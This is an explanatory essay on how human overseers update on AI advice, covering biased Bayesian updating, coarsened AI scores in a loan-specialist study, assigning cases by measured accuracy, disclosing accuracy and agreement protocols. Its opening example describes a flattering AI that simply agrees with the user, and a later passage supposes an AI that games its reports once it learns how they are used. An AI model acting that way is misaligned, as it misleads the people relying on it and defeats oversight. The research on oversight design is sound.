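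A user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can still be misled if she is wrong about how the AI produces its answers. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 60% chance that a contract clause is valid. She asks an AI several times, believing that each reply comes from a fresh search of the case law and is right 80% of the time. The AI actually agrees with whatever she seems to think, so its replies contain no information about the clause and her estimate should stay at 60%.

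| Times the AI has agreed | Her belief if she never suspects agreeableness | Her belief if she gives it a 10% chance at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 86% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 60% |

In the middle column, the lawyer's model is misspecified because it assigns zero probability to the AI being agreeable. Each reply fits what she expects of a good adviser, so she becomes certain that the AI is one. In the last column, her model includes the truth, but she still becomes much too confident at first. Unbroken agreement begins to look suspicious only after many replies, since an independent adviser would have disagreed at some point. Most users would decide long before the thirtieth reply.

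She could find out much sooner by asking the same question in a new conversation while appearing to hold the opposite view. An independent adviser would tend to repeat its answer, while an agreeable one would reverse it. Hiding her view from the AI would be better still, because it would then have nothing to agree with.

### Which remedy fits which cause

If an overseer's own behaviour hides the evidence, she needs to see outcomes that don't depend on her choices. An organisation could run the AI alongside her on tasks she does herself and show her how often it would have been right. If she accepts everything, it could check a random sample of the accepted work and tell her the results. It could also compensate her for the expected loss from a trial. In the running example, 1 point per task would make the pessimistic overseer indifferent, and a little more would persuade her to try the AI.

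These remedies are less effective when her model leaves out the truth. Suppose someone makes the firm in the earlier example try the AI on everything. If the firm had been using no AI, it now discovers that the AI is better than people overall and keeps using it, which raises its successes from 10.1 to 13.2 out of 20. It stays at 13.2 although 14.4 is possible, and further results of the same kind will not change its beliefs. To do better, it has to stop inferring the AI's success on one type of task from its success on the other. Presenting the AI as a black box may help, since participants who saw it presented that way ended up with unrelated estimates for the two types of problem.

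An organisation can test whether an overseer's wrong beliefs come from a lack of evidence or from a wrong model of the AI by showing her a large set of outcomes by type of task and then asking for her estimates. If she lacked evidence, her estimates should move close to the true rates. If the firm's managers saw that the AI had succeeded on 66% of both types and still predicted 90% and 42% for the next batch, they would need a different model rather than more data.

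## Which designs work when the overseer's beliefs are unknown or mistaken?

Correcting an overseer's model of an AI takes time, and her organisation may never learn what she believes, but it can still choose what the AI shows her and which cases she handles. If she shares the designer's prior, wants the same outcome and updates by Bayes' rule, the best design shows her all the AI's information, because she can ignore whatever doesn't help. Showing her everything can do harm if she misreads it, as when AI predictions moved radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction.

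In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theory for treating too much as common knowledge, including people's probability estimates about one another. He expected the theory to become useful in practice only if theorists repeatedly weakened such assumptions. Economists call this the Wilson doctrine and cite it in favour of designs that work without detailed knowledge of what people believe.

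### Showing her less

One such design gives the overseer a coarser signal. Suppose half of all loan applicants repay, and a loan officer should approve a loan whenever repayment is more likely than not. The AI's score already takes into account everything she has read, so it is the best available estimate. But she treats the score as independent evidence, and gives it half the weight that would be right for independent evidence.

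Suppose she reads an application and estimates the chance of repayment at 40%. An AI score of 60% raises her estimate to 45%, and she refuses a loan she should approve. A score of 90% raises it to 67%, and she approves. Now suppose the AI reports only that the score is above 50%, and scores of 60% and 90% are equally common in that range. Her estimate is then the average of the two, 56%, and she approves both kinds of loan.

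The table shows what happens to 100 applications, half with each score, for officers who start from different readings.

| Officer's own reading | Given the exact score | Told only "above 50%" | Right decisions with the exact score | Right decisions with "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Refuses all | Refuses all | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | Approves only the 90s | Refuses all | 65 | 25 |
| 40% | Approves only the 90s | Approves all | 65 | 75 |

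The vaguer signal helps the officer with mild doubts because grouping weak scores with strong ones makes the weak ones more convincing. It also makes the strong ones less convincing, which harms the officer who starts at 30%. A cut-off between 60% and 90% would suit her better.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proves that if scores are continuous, a designer who knew the officer's own reading of each case could always find a single cut-off that works better than showing the exact score. Designers seldom know that reading. Without it, the best single cut-off for everyone is close to the score at which someone who saw only the score would be indifferent, which is 50% for these loans and would be 70% in the running example.

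This approximation is good if a small change in the cut-off has little effect on who follows the signal, and if the cases in which people follow it resemble the rest. The theory doesn't specify the officer's bias and mainly assumes that a higher score never makes her less willing to approve. The designer therefore needs a reliable score and must know the payoffs, but doesn't need to know what the officer believes. However, the result only compares cut-offs with each other. Whether the best cut-off beats the exact score depends on how many officers resemble each row of the table.

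#### The test with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned $0.10 for every right decision. The AI had access to everything in the application.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
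| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cut-off beat the exact probability by 4 points, or by about 3 when the researchers adjusted for differences between applications. The other two cut-offs did no better than the exact probability, so the gain depends on where the cut-off lies. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% cut-off than with the exact probability. They usually approved loans when they thought the chance of repayment was above 50% and refused them when they thought it was below. Most of their errors therefore came from mistaken beliefs about repayment rather than from decisions that contradicted those beliefs.

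Following the AI on every application would have produced the right decision 82% of the time, so coarsening recovered only about a third of what the specialists lost by misusing the exact probability. Coarsening makes sense here only if a person has to make the decision. It could also work less well for someone who knows things the AI doesn't, since she can no longer tell a slight disagreement from a strong one.

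The average gain combines very different results for men and women. Compared with having no AI, the 50% cut-off raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although the two groups were about equally accurate without AI. Using a model fitted to each specialist's decisions, the researchers predict that personal cut-offs would add another 2.5 points. Setting these cut-offs would require a record of how each specialist responds to the AI.

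#### When can coarsening recover the best outcome?

*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives an exact condition for coarsening to achieve the best possible outcome. The sender must be able to sort the information into categories that are both safe and lossless. A category is safe if the biased receiver takes the best action for it. The categories are lossless if they keep all the value that the information would have for someone who used it perfectly.

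In the loan example, reporting only "above 50%" loses nothing of value, because approval is right at both 60% and 90%. It is safe for the officer who starts at 40%, but not for the one who starts at 30%. Braghieri also finds that biased updating is hardest to mitigate in the decisions where information would be most valuable to a Bayesian, so coarsening may help least in those decisions.

Not every model of biased receivers favours coarser signals. In *Inform and persuade* (2026), a benevolent expert advises someone who overlooks part of the problem or updates irrationally. Better information can then be harmful, yet full disclosure is still the expert's best policy. Coarse advice can also result from the cost of reviewing a case. In Yang's (2025) *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, a person must incur a fixed cost to start a review. The provider's best advice is coarse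 because it matters through whether it triggers a review, and finer distinctions are of little use.

### Assigning cases by measured accuracy

A designer can also let the AI decide some cases alone. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) choose among such designs without modelling the overseer's beliefs. They measure one curve, V(x), the share of cases people get right when the AI reports probability x that a statement is true. The AI's reports must be calibrated.

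The curve V(x) already includes the effects of bias, distrust and reduced effort, so the designer doesn't need to separate them. An AI deciding alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate a case when this probability is higher than V(x), and otherwise leave it to a person.

Whether to give people exact reports depends on the shape of the curve that plots their accuracy against the AI's reported probability. In the data, people were right about 73% of the time at a report of 0.24, 64% at 0.57 and 79% at 0.81. Suppose the AI's probability is 0.24 for 42% of statements and 0.81 for the rest. With exact reports, people would get about 76% right. If they saw only the average, 0.57, they would get 64% right. Replacing exact reports with their average lowers accuracy whenever the curve bends upwards.

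#### The key assumption

The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability the AI reports. Accuracy after a report of 0.7 must be the same whether the AI's own estimate is always 0.7 or is 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The wording of the report must not matter either. This assumption lets the designer predict the results of untested designs.

The assumption can fail when people and the AI share evidence. Suppose a person has exactly the same information as the AI. If that information leaves the answer uncertain and the AI reports 0.5, she can only guess. If the AI instead reports 0.5 for a mix of statements that the information shows to be true and statements it shows to be false, she can tell which are which and gets them all right. Dreyfuss and Hoong object to the assumption on these grounds, since the loan specialists in their study saw only information that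 the AI also had.

#### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements from Wikipedia. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements after seeing a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could look things up and earned 35 cents for each right answer. The resulting curve implied that the AI should decide alone when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time.

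In the second stage, about 2,000 other people worked under five designs, and the researchers compared the results with their predictions.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people get no case-by-case help on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
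| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything with no case-by-case help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result, but the errors taken together are larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.01). One likely reason is that the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people, which slightly violates the key assumption. The predicted ranking held except where differences were too small to distinguish from chance, so the method worked well for choosing a design.

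The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Letting people decide the cases where it was uncertain, without showing them its probability, raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Showing them the probability added only another 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work. When people had to decide every case, however, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points.

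Replacing the exact probability with one of three values made no detectable difference, but the loan specialists did better with a coarser signal. The experiments differ in the task, the participants, the number of signals and how much information people had that the AI lacked, any of which might explain the different results. A designer should measure how people respond before deciding to withhold detail.

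#### Over-confidence or distrust?

When the AI was confident, people would have done better by following it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's over-confidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their distrust of the AI. A perfect Bayesian would have gained 2.2 points. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule. A simpler measure also suggests over-confidence, since 29% of the statements that people called certainly false were true.

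The radiologists in the earlier experiment mainly underweighted the AI's evidence. They gave it a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence slightly less than the correct weight of 1. In the same type of model, the fact-checkers mainly overweighted their own evidence, giving it 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. These different errors can produce similar estimates. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, a person's own evidence points to a 30% chance of one of them, and independent evidence from the AI points to a 75% chance of the same outcome. Bayes' rule gives a combined estimate of 56%, while the fact-checkers' weights give 38% and the radiologists' weights give 39%.

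The radiologist and the fact-checker would make the same decision for different reasons. Better information about the AI might help the radiologist, but the fact-checker needs to learn how often she herself is wrong. A designer who uses V(x) to assign cases doesn't need to know which problem an overseer has.

#### A better AI

The researchers also used the curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With internet access, it was right on 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best design would still give people 13.9% of cases, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o on the same statements, but would raise total accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

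These figures assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o. Users who had heard how good the new model was might rely on it more. The method also needs true outcomes to measure the curve and to keep the reports calibrated. That would be harder with an AI that gains when people accept its recommendations and can change its reports once it learns how the designer uses them.

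### Telling people how good the AI is

If the overseer is wrong about the AI's accuracy, the obvious remedy is to tell her the true figure. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them.

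The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Half the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
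| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Participants' beliefs explain the pattern. Those who weren't shown an accuracy figure expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Disclosing the figure reduced reliance on the two weaker versions and made no detectable difference for the best one, which was as accurate as people expected. An accuracy figure also changed little in the earlier age experiment, where it was close to what people already believed. None of the AIs in the lie-detection experiment was better than expected, so the results don't show whether disclosure can correct under-reliance.

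The evidence that disclosing the AI's accuracy improved people's answers is weaker than the evidence that it changed their reliance. With the weakest AI, people who knew its accuracy were right 25% of the time in the end, compared with 26% for those who didn't. Disclosure looks helpful in that case only when final answers are compared with each group's first guesses, which happened to be worse in the informed group. With the AI that was right 40% of the time, the informed group's final answers were right more often, at 44% compared with 38%.

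The figure was also unusually precise, because it described the AI's record on the same five transcripts. A real user gets an average from past cases, which may not apply to her case. She also has to know her own accuracy to use that average. Informed participants still switched to the weakest AI's guess 14% of the time, although their own first guesses on those transcripts were right more often than the AI's. An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the AI's evidence overlaps with the user's own.

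### Exchanging estimates until they agree

An overseer who disagrees with an AI could also talk it through. In the simplest procedure, she and the AI take turns stating their current probability, and each revises it after hearing the other's. Aumann's theorem implies that honest Bayesians with a common prior will end up agreeing, but it doesn't establish how long this takes. Aaronson found in *The Complexity of Agreement* that it doesn't take very long, though he had expected it to.

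Let ε be the largest gap that still counts as agreement, and δ the chance that the gap remains larger than that. With a common prior, the number of messages needed is of order

1/(δε²).

This number doesn't depend on how much either side knows. It also holds if each message is a two-bit summary instead of an exact probability.

A numerical example shows why disagreement can't last. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 70% for each of 100 cases, and is calibrated. The overseer adds her own evidence and revises the probability to 90% for half of the cases and 50% for the other half. If her estimates are calibrated too, 45 cases in the first half and 25 in the second turn out true, which matches the AI's expected total of 70. The average squared error is 0.21 for the AI's estimates and 0.17 for hers. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the gap between her estimate and the AI's in each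 case.

Each reply that differs from the last estimate therefore reduces the average error by the average squared gap between the two. As long as the two sides differ by more than ε in at least a fraction δ of cases, each message reduces the error by at least δε². The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. To agree within 10 points in 90% of cases, the two sides need at most 1,000 messages per case. To agree within 20 points in 80% of cases, they need at most 125.

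These are upper limits, and many conversations would end much sooner. Aaronson gives examples in which this procedure needs almost 1/ε² bits, and shows that another procedure can need fewer. The two sides can agree on a wrong estimate, although under a common prior each reply is at least as accurate on average as the one before.

#### What she would have to do

The calculations required of the overseer are a bigger obstacle than the number of messages. She needs a prior over every possible state of the world, and 30 yes-or-no facts make more than a billion states. To interpret the AI's number, she must also know which number it would report in each state. After each message, she has to rule out the states that don't fit and recalculate the probabilities of the rest.

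Aaronson shows that parties with limited computing power can imitate this convincingly if they add some random noise to their messages. The computing time doesn't depend on the number of facts, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1. He calls the method impractical.

Real conversations also look very different from the procedure. Suppose the overseer has said 5% and the AI answers 90%. If both follow the procedure, the AI should expect her next estimate to be 90% on average, because she will combine its number with evidence it doesn't have, which could raise or lower her estimate. In the age experiment, participants usually didn't change their estimates at all.

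#### Without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior. For two parties and one task with D possible states, the number of messages is at most of order

D + 1/(ε²δ²).

The two sides still need to know how each other's information is organised, but they can begin with any priors. The proof shows that, with high probability, they can find a common prior as they exchange messages. Doing so adds the D term to the limit on the number of messages, which for N parties and M tasks is of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). With 30 yes-or-no facts, this raises the limit from about a thousand messages to more than a billion.

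Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes that no procedure can avoid the difficulty when the number of tasks or parties is exponentially large. Noisy messages and limited computing power make the difficulty exponentially worse.

#### Calibration instead of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition that an organisation can check. The overseer and the AI discuss many cases in turn and learn the outcome of each. Each party's estimates must be calibrated given the other's latest estimate. For example, among the cases where the AI estimated 70% and the overseer then estimated 90%, about 90% should turn out true.

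The argument about squared error needs only this. It didn't use the priors, just the fact that 45 of the 50 cases at 90% and 25 of the 50 at 50% turned out true. The researchers therefore recover Aaronson's result under weaker assumptions, without requiring either side to be a perfect Bayesian or know how the other thinks. In another version of the procedure, the overseer says which action she would take instead of stating probabilities, and the AI revises its prediction until they agree.

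This is much closer to what Wilson asked for, since it relies on a record rather than on beliefs nobody can observe. But it still requires a lot of the overseer, and the fact-checkers would fail even a basic calibration test because they were so often wrong when certain. Software could convert an overseer's stated numbers into the frequencies in her record before the AI used them, but only if she responded to the AI consistently enough for the record to stay valid. The record must also include outcomes for cases where she rejected the AI's advice.
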